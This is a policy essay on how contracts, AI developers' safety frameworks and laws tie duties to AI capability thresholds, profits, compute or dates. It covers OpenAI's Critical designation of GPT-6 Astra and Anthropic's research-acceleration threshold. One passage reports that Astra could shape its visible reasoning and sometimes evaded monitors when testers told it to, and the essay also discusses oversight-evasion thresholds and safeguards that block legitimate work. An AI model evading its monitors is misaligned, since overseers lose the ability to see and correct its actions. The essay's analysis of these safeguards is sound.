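### Milestone payments after mergers

When a large drug company buys a small one, the two often disagree about what an untested drug is worth. They can agree on a price by making part of it depend on the drug's progress. In 2018, for example, Alexion bought Syntimmune for $400 million upfront and up to $800 million more, depending on eight milestones for an experimental antibody.

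| Trigger | Payment |
|---|---|
| Successful early (Phase 1) trial | $130 million |
| First patient dosed in a pivotal trial, for each of two diseases | $240 million in total |
| US approval, for each of two diseases | $300 million in total |
| European approval, including prices or reimbursement in three of five countries, for each of two diseases | $50 million in total |
| Annual sales of $1 billion | $80 million |

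Most of these triggers are clear, but the deal still led to a lawsuit in Delaware's Court of Chancery. AstraZeneca bought Alexion in July 2021 after promising its own shareholders $500 million in recurring savings from the purchase. Alexion stopped developing the antibody that December. In 2024 the court decided that the drug had met the Phase 1 milestone and awarded the sellers $130 million. It also found that Alexion had broken its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach the other milestones.

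The judge then had to value seven payments for events that might never have happened. Zurn (2025), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, multiplied each payment by the probability that the drug would have earned it and adjusted for the delay. By this method, a $150 million payment with a 30 percent chance is worth $45 million before the adjustment. The total was $180.9 million, about 27 percent of the possible $670 million, plus interest. The sellers had sought the full amount, arguing that Alexion had acted to avoid paying, but the judge thought this would give them a windfall, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Applies Conditional Probability to Calculate Damages in Earnout Dispute* (2025). Alexion owed less than the sum of the two awards because it had a counterclaim to set against them.

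The court had in effect turned seven all-or-nothing payments into one smooth amount. The case also shows that a clear trigger can shift a dispute to another question instead of preventing it. Regulators plainly hadn't approved the drug, so the parties argued about whether Alexion had tried hard enough, which is a vague standard. An AI developer that agreed to pay its investor when a model reached a certain benchmark score could cause the same argument by cancelling the model.

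A precise trigger can also become obsolete. In 2019, Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more, mainly if the robots received a type of US regulatory clearance called 510(k). Four months after the deal closed, the regulator confirmed that robots like these would need a more rigorous review instead, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains. The sellers said that Johnson & Johnson should have pursued the new route to the first milestone, but Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed in January 2026. *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) held that a court may fill a gap in a contract only if the parties could not have anticipated the problem, and that they could have anticipated this one. The ruling cost the sellers $300 million in damages, though they won on most other points. Their law firm,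 Selendy Gay (2026), puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

People who draft AGI clauses today should take that ruling seriously. They know that benchmarks become outdated and that AI may improve unevenly, so a court following the same principle probably wouldn't grant them relief if their chosen test stopped making sense.

### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Drug regulators and meteorologists do their work whether or not merger contracts and catastrophe bonds depend on it, and they have no reason to care who gets paid. No public body certifies AGI, so the parties have to create a panel to decide whether it has been reached and agree on who sits on it.

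AI developers also have much more control over the trigger. Jamaica can't affect the strength of the hurricane that determines whether its bond pays out. Alexion could stop testing its drug but couldn't approve it. An AI developer trains the model, decides when to release it, and often runs the tests and publishes the results.

The judge's method in the Alexion case would be hard to apply to AGI. Companies have tested thousands of drugs, so an expert witness could estimate the drug's chances from a database of similar molecules. Even then, the estimates varied widely. Soon after the merger, the sellers' largest shareholder had put the chance of a first US approval at 53 percent. Alexion cut its own estimates for the two diseases it was pursuing in 2021 from 34 and 30 percent to 10 percent each. AGI has no earlier successes and failures to count, so a court would have to choose between forecasters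 who disagree by decades.

An AGI dispute is in one way easier to resolve than the Alexion dispute, because nobody will ever know whether Alexion's drug would have worked. If AI keeps improving, it will eventually meet even the strictest definition of AGI, so the parties are arguing about when it does, and a court can put a monetary value on a delay.

A late decision that the threshold was crossed can be remedied only if the consequence is money. If a court decides two years late that an investor's payments should have stopped, it can order a refund with interest, but it can't undo two years of OpenAI racing a rival it should have stopped competing with.

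## Separate thresholds for separate dangers in developers' safety frameworks

Compensation can't undo the harm if a developer overlooks a dangerous capability in its model, so leading AI developers have written safety frameworks in which they promise to act before a danger arrives. These frameworks set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability the developer names. The developer tests its models for that capability and promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further with any model that has it.

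Researchers call such promises "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help, and delay the release if necessary. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. The next month, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on AI companies to make if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed the idea in a 2024 paper. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the policy's third version, uses the same term. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with similar policies.

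If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in 20 years can still agree on what a developer should do when one appears.

The design also works well when capability is uneven, because a developer can judge each danger separately. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI formally decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity, but left users to decide whether the model was AGI.

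### What the thresholds trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic training real help in making a known weapon. It is Critical if it can help an expert create a dangerous new one, or do all the laboratory work itself when connected to the right equipment.

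OpenAI presets scores on automated tests to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but the scores alone don't decide whether it has. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. A board committee oversees them. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

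Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, Google has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends how strongly to protect the model's weights from theft. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

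| Framework | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Security controls during development and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which then apply during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked | Safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk before release |
| Google DeepMind | Critical | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security |

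OpenAI and Google differ most in how they treat unreleased models. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can be too dangerous even to keep training. For misuse risks, Google requires safeguards on how people use a model only when it releases the model to outsiders, because it considers background checks and access controls enough to stop its own staff from misusing it. Google is stricter about AI research, where risky internal uses also need safeguards.

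Anthropic began with the most demanding promise of the three. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is organised around regular risk reports, rules for outside review of those reports, and a roadmap of safety goals. It still has capability thresholds, but they now mostly affect what Anthropic has to demonstrate and publish.

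### When a test can no longer rule out a danger

Gradual improvement causes problems for separate thresholds too. A developer can use easy tests to show that a weak model is safe. If the model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it can't guide anyone through making one. But a model that answers them all isn't necessarily dangerous, because making a weapon also requires materials, practical skill and many steps that written questions leave out. To show that it is dangerous, the developer would need something like a laboratory trial, in which novices attempt similar but harmless work with and without the AI. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a better model may be released before they finish.

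Suppose easy tests can rule out danger only in models that score below 50 on some scale of biological ability, and a realistic trial can demonstrate danger only in models that score above 80. If models gain 15 points a year, there will be a disputed period of two years, even if nobody outside the company is arguing, because the developer will be unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous.

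Developers have mostly responded by applying safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule this out as it had for earlier models. In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. The next month, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it released the first model that it "treated as High" in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

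Google went further and included this doubt in a threshold. A model reaches one of Google's tracked levels when it is aware enough of its situation and good enough at getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. This wording is sensible for gradual progress because Google must act even if it hasn't proved that the danger exists.

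A safety framework should require much less evidence that a model is dangerous for a cheap safeguard than for an expensive halt. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $200 million. If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent all of that harm, they are worth the money if the model is at least 25 percent likely to be dangerous. If the only way to prevent the harm is a halt that costs $150 million, the model has to be at least 75 percent likely to be dangerous.

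Precaution has drawbacks beyond the developer's own expenses. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including efforts by people to defend their systems against attack. And if a developer treats every new model as dangerous, outsiders can no longer use the threshold to tell which models really are.

A safeguard that a framework requires may also fail. Anthropic introduced classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, when its framework required them. In August 2026, it disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in them for eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

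### OpenAI designates Astra as Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

The Preparedness Framework instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework contains no Critical standard. OpenAI had no Critical models when it published this version in April 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one. It had not updated the framework when Astra arrived.

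| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
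| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI went from doubt to a firm finding in 25 days, far faster than anyone has managed in biology. Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from more recent ones. Experts then watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. A developer can run such a demonstration safely on its own computers because they can run the same software an attacker would target. Nobody can safely demonstrate that a model can help start an epidemic, so the "cannot rule out" period will probably stay long in biology however good the tests become.

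It is harder to tell how much the threshold slowed OpenAI down. According to OpenAI, the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra, and the company used the time to secure the systems in which it trains models. The suspicion that Astra was Critical led to a narrower measure, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as pausing activities that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. Smaller-scale training continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", which is a broader reason than either the incident or the threshold. The episode shows that OpenAI was willing to slow down, but it is weak evidence that the company would have done so because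 of the threshold alone.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers between the company's experiments and the internet, and a system that monitors the models' reasoning and actions. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also encrypted saved copies of Astra and required each new version to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor.

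However, one of these safeguards, monitoring, was becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. In other tests, Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor, which gave OpenAI some reason to think it would need the monitors less, although a developer needs its monitors most when those other tests are wrong.

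On a strict reading, OpenAI did not keep its promise to halt, because it kept developing Astra for weeks after it suspected that the model was Critical, while its framework still had no Critical standard. OpenAI can reasonably answer that in early August it had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical, and that by the time it made the designation, it had publicly described the safeguards and put them in place. The promise requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but doesn't require it to include them in the framework.

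One weakness in the promise is that OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself. It also decides when a model is Critical, so it can finish the standard before making that designation. That is roughly what happened, although nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the designation on purpose.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising, "at the moment of need", safeguards that the framework was supposed to supply. The coalition credits OpenAI with pausing some work and recognising the problem, but objects that OpenAI did not promise to revise the framework until after a serious incident. It adds that the framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had said it would review it at least once a year.

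The criticism is largely right. Nobody could have written good safeguards for Astra in 2023, when OpenAI drafted the first version of its framework, but the instruction to halt was there for exactly that situation. OpenAI also had plenty of warning, since it had been treating models as High in cybersecurity for six months.

The two sides also disagree about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, because it leaves out the promise to stop developing Critical models and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the promise to halt still stands in the Preparedness Framework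 but isn't in the document that regulators can enforce.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this. The proposal suits gradual progress better than a Critical threshold does, because it would apply to every such run without anyone first having to decide whether a model had reached the threshold.

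### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

All three developers have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they set it at very different points. This threshold is the closest thing in their frameworks to an AGI clause.

| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
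| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman researcher, or OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but would be far from OpenAI's Critical one. Under Google's wording, it could argue that it had or had not met the threshold, because Google doesn't say how much acceleration counts as substantial.

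In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It also points out that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on.

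METR's first objection is the more important one. If AI takes over research gradually, full automation comes at the end of a long period of acceleration, and much of the danger could arrive earlier. A developer that watches only for full automation could correctly report that its model was below the threshold until it was too late to prepare.

Outside review also lagged behind new models. METR (2026) posted its review in May, a month after Anthropic announced the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover.

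Anthropic became steadily less sure that it was below the threshold. In its August risk report, which SiliconANGLE covered, it said that the pace of progress hadn't doubled but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its models were scoring near the top of its best tests of automated research, so those tests could no longer show that the threshold was far away. That autumn, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026, it filed another amendment saying that it had.

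*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with the previous day's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model. In the card, Anthropic said it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In the filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of anything it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

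The wording matters because an observed speed-up is a late warning. A company needs months of results to tell a lasting acceleration from a lucky release. If progress doubles and the company takes six months to be sure, by then it has made what used to be a year's progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold has the same problem on a larger scale, since four months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 20 months' worth of 2024 progress. OpenAI labels this half of its definition a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator, a superhuman AI researcher.

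Anthropic's threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it, which gives more time to prepare. The drawback, as with OpenAI's charter, is that a forecast depends on the forecaster. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectations against a test score, and a company with different incentives could have kept expecting the threshold to be a year away. METR provided some outside evidence in this case, estimating from internal data that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled, though not entirely because of AI. Anthropic therefore seems to have been candid about its expectations while staying cautious about what it had observed. Writing in a prospectus probably encouraged both, since a company can be liable for misleading investors there.

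Anthropic didn't announce a pause or withdraw Mythos 5.2 after this admission. It had already said in August, according to Axios, that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Unlike a declaration of AGI under the Microsoft contract, the admission didn't move billions of dollars between companies, so it was much easier for Anthropic to make. A developer is more likely to be honest about a threshold when little depends on it, but such a threshold also restrains the developer less.

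A threshold for the pace of research is also hard to match with a safeguard. A developer can refuse to release a model that can help make weapons, but if a company's whole research process has sped up, there may be no single model to hold back. Google expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into its researchers' work, and gives this as a reason for not recommending its strictest security for any one model's weights at that stage. Delaying a release wouldn't help much either, because the company would still use the model internally to build the next one.

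### Rewriting thresholds as models approach them

All three developers have changed their thresholds, duties or both as their models improved. Anthropic's framework went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI has revised its framework less often but says another revision is coming.

Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic also admitted that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

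The ambiguity was real, as the case of Claude Opus 4 shows, but it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause. A company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold could define the threshold more clearly, or pause when in doubt. Competition explains the change better, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to less careful rivals, and the world might be no safer. That argument is serious, but it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and its models were too weak for the promise to slow the company down.

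OpenAI gave a different reason for planning to rewrite its framework, telling Axios that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023. The 2025 version had already removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. It had also dropped persuasion as a category, because OpenAI thought that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies could deal with it. Google still has what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation, so the two companies disagree about which dangers belong in a framework.

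Google's latest change made its framework stricter in one respect, by adding tracked levels that give Google duties at lower levels of capability than the critical ones. Google DeepMind (2025) had said that it wanted to address risks in proportion to their severity, and a lower tier is a natural way to do that. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the change an improvement but the new section on governance thin, and says that Google still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The complaint is fair, since the section is a single paragraph and the framework leaves the decision on whether a risk is acceptable to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is.

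Google can also change its response without publishing a new version. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give early warning. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may raise the alert threshold. It can also wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing the exact safeguards. This flexibility is useful because a safeguard picked in 2024 might not work on a model from 2026, but it means outsiders can't tell in advance what Google has promised to do.

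Developers learn a great deal about a danger as their models approach it, so a revision isn't necessarily a broken promise. But the pressure to relax a duty is greatest just when the duty is about to apply, which is also when the developer knows most about whether the duty makes sense. An outsider who sees only the new text can't easily tell whether pressure or knowledge caused the change. It helps to look at whether the developer tightened or loosened its commitments. Google added duties as its models improved. Anthropic removed its most burdensome promise but agreed to publish more. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in practice before it had revised the text.

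Some duties can also weaken because of what other companies do. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Google may likewise accept weaker security if equally capable models from other companies have no better protection, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The reasoning is that one company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, so these exceptions shouldn't lead to a complete race to the bottom, but they do let the least careful developer influence how careful the others have to be.

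## Commitments tied to money, computing power, dates or pace

Developers write and judge their own capability thresholds, so outsiders have to trust their tests. A commitment can instead depend on something easier to check, such as a company's profits, the computing power it used or the date. Nobody has to test an AI to apply such a commitment, but each of these measures can become a poor guide to what AI can do. Some recent proposals would limit how fast AI improves, which again requires someone to measure capability.

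### Profits and the Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-developed proposal based on money. A company that signs the clause promises to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever become enormous, and it signs before it has any serious prospect of earning that much. The paper defines a windfall as profits that no firm could earn without breakthroughs in AI that transform the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for example by retraining people who lose their jobs to automation.

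The proposed schedule works like an income tax with brackets, but the brackets are set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
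| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10 percent of its profits. It never ends up with less by earning more, as O'Keefe and colleagues required. They also wanted companies to owe small sums well before a true windfall, so that everyone could see whether the payments worked.

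The brackets depend on world product because the clause concerns how rich one company becomes compared with everyone else. If world product were twice as large in 2060, the same $5 trillion would be less than 1 percent of it, and the company would owe only about $45 billion.

Nobody has to declare that AGI has arrived. The company's accountants calculate its profits, auditors check them, and bodies such as the World Bank already estimate world product. Two companies with the same profits owe the same amount, even if one thinks it has built AGI and the other thinks AGI is impossible.

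Like the profit test in Microsoft's 2023 contract, though, this schedule doesn't necessarily track capability. Under it, the oil company Saudi Aramco would have owed about $600 million for 2022, when it earned about $161 billion and world product was roughly $100 trillion. A developer with transformative AI would owe nothing if it spent all its revenue on data centres. This mismatch is acceptable in a promise to share wealth, because there is nothing to share until someone has earned it. But profits would be a bad trigger for safeguards, since a model could do great harm long before it made any money.

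The clause was cheap to sign in 2019 because a windfall seemed unlikely and distant. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and owing the same sum every year afterwards, the paper estimates an expected cost of about $650 million in 2010 dollars. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars. If the company instead had a 10 percent chance of reaching those profits in ten years, the expected cost would be about $190 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. Shareholders who would have accepted the clause in 2019 would probably oppose it today.

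The legal case for the clause also weakens the longer a company waits to sign it. Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts would judge the promise by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him over $5.3 billion but looked reasonable when the company was small. A board that signed just before a windfall couldn't use this argument.

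The most obvious objection is that governments should tax such profits instead. The paper concedes that taxation might be better overall, but replies that the clause requires only the consent of individual companies and could send money across borders, which most taxes don't. Other critics worry that the clause would discourage investment. In the top bracket, a project that would have returned 20 percent returns 10 percent, so the company may not pursue it. Investors may also prefer rivals that haven't signed, which would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage.

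Enforcement may be the hardest problem. If a company abandoned the promise before it earned a windfall, a court would have to decide what the promise was worth. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that if the parties agreed on a damages formula in advance, English courts might treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The parties could ask a panel of experts to set the damages instead, but the experts' judgement might become outdated, or the developer might insist on including people who doubt that powerful AI is possible. The clause avoids arguments about the arrival of powerful AI as long as everyone complies, but a lawsuit could easily revive them.

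No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest recent pledge is in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). In October the company said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approved, and a further 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in its value above a baseline. The extra shares are at the board's discretion, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the pledge is much weaker than a contract with an outside charity.

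The formula is also ambiguous. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic's value reaches $5 trillion. The fund could hold 21 percent of the shares if each step is worth 50 percent of the baseline (eight steps), but only 11 percent if each step is a 50 percent rise on the previous one (three steps), a difference worth $500 billion. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that AI companies haven't settled how their plans to share wealth would work, how transparent the plans would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries.

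### Computing power and revenue in law

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need special rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set the threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test.

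| Law | Compute | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | No test | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No test | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53, large developers | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | The same, plus publish a safety framework |
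| RAISE Act, large developers | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Before the law took effect, the legislature amended it to use California's revenue threshold instead. A bipartisan federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would also define large developers by revenue above $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

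Developers calculate the computing power used in training themselves. For a standard language model, they multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. Developers can do this calculation before training starts, but they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists.

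In Europe, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass the compute threshold. Passing it creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests that it belongs in the category, and it can change the threshold without a new law. In California and New York, a developer is exempt from the duties of large developers if it falls below either of the two thresholds, so a mistake in one measure is enough to exempt it.

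A laboratory could raise $10 billion from investors, spend it all on training and sell nothing. Without revenue, it would not count as large, even if it had the most capable model in the world. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the expense of compliance, which is a sensible aim, but a company's spending on AI would have been a better guide to how much compliance it could afford. New York's original test came closer to measuring that spending.

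Compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third every year. An equally capable model would take about 6.7 × 10^25 operations next year, below the American threshold, and 7.4 × 10^24 after three years, below the European one. If today's model is dangerous enough to need special rules, so are the later models, and more companies can afford to build them.

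Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers and gives it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Whether the law covers the small model depends on which compute developers must count. The EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data as well as the main training run. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and other modifications.

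A fixed compute threshold can also cover models that nobody worries about. A company that trains inefficiently can cross it with a mediocre model, and more ordinary models will cross it as chips get cheaper. Meanwhile, it will still miss some efficient models that people should worry about. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but also miss more of the efficient ones.

Reasoning at run time also weakens the proxy, because a model can solve harder problems by working on them for longer, with no change in its training compute. The model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. If it answers a billion questions and reasons for 100,000 tokens on each, it uses 8 × 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as its training took. None of these count toward the thresholds. A lawmaker could try to include them, but the developer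 could then no longer calculate the total in advance, because it would depend on how customers used the model after its release.

These are good reasons not to treat 10^26 operations as a legal definition of dangerous AI, but weaker reasons not to use it as a filter. In comments to a Californian working group, the legal research institute LawAI accepted that thresholds are imperfect and easy to criticise, but called them necessary for tailoring rules. If a developer that crosses the threshold has to test its model and publish the results, a false alarm creates some paperwork, and the tests can then show whether the model is dangerous.

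The case for using a compute threshold weakens as the consequences of crossing it grow. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 US Senate bill used the same 10^26 threshold as California's SB 53, but would have barred developers above it from deploying a model unless they complied with a federal testing programme. The fines would have been at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The Senate bill would therefore have given developers much more reason to redesign their training to stay just below the threshold.

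### Expiry dates and review dates

A date is the easiest trigger to verify. In 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI set fixed dates for the end of their payments and licence, so neither company can bring the 2030 date forward by arguing about benchmarks. Lawmakers use dates for the same reason. The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

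If the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task an AI can do, doubled every four months, it would double nine times during the three-year ban on state laws and end up about 500 times longer. The ban would stay the same throughout, as it would if progress stopped in the first month. A date is connected to risk only through the forecast its drafters used to choose it, and the Act's critics clearly had a different forecast. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, as saying that the draft did too little to justify preventing states from passing their own safeguards.

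By December the politics had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan, who had co-sponsored the June draft, was behind one of them. A three-year term agreed in June would still have had two and a half years to run.

Dates that delay the start of a duty have the same weakness. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, another of the three bills, would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully autonomous AI researcher. Some delay is unavoidable because regulators need time to hire staff and write rules, but a developer can use that time to finish a risky project before the rules apply.

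A start date can be useful when the duty makes sense at any level of capability. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An audit is still useful if AI improves more slowly than expected, so requiring one by a fixed date does little harm.

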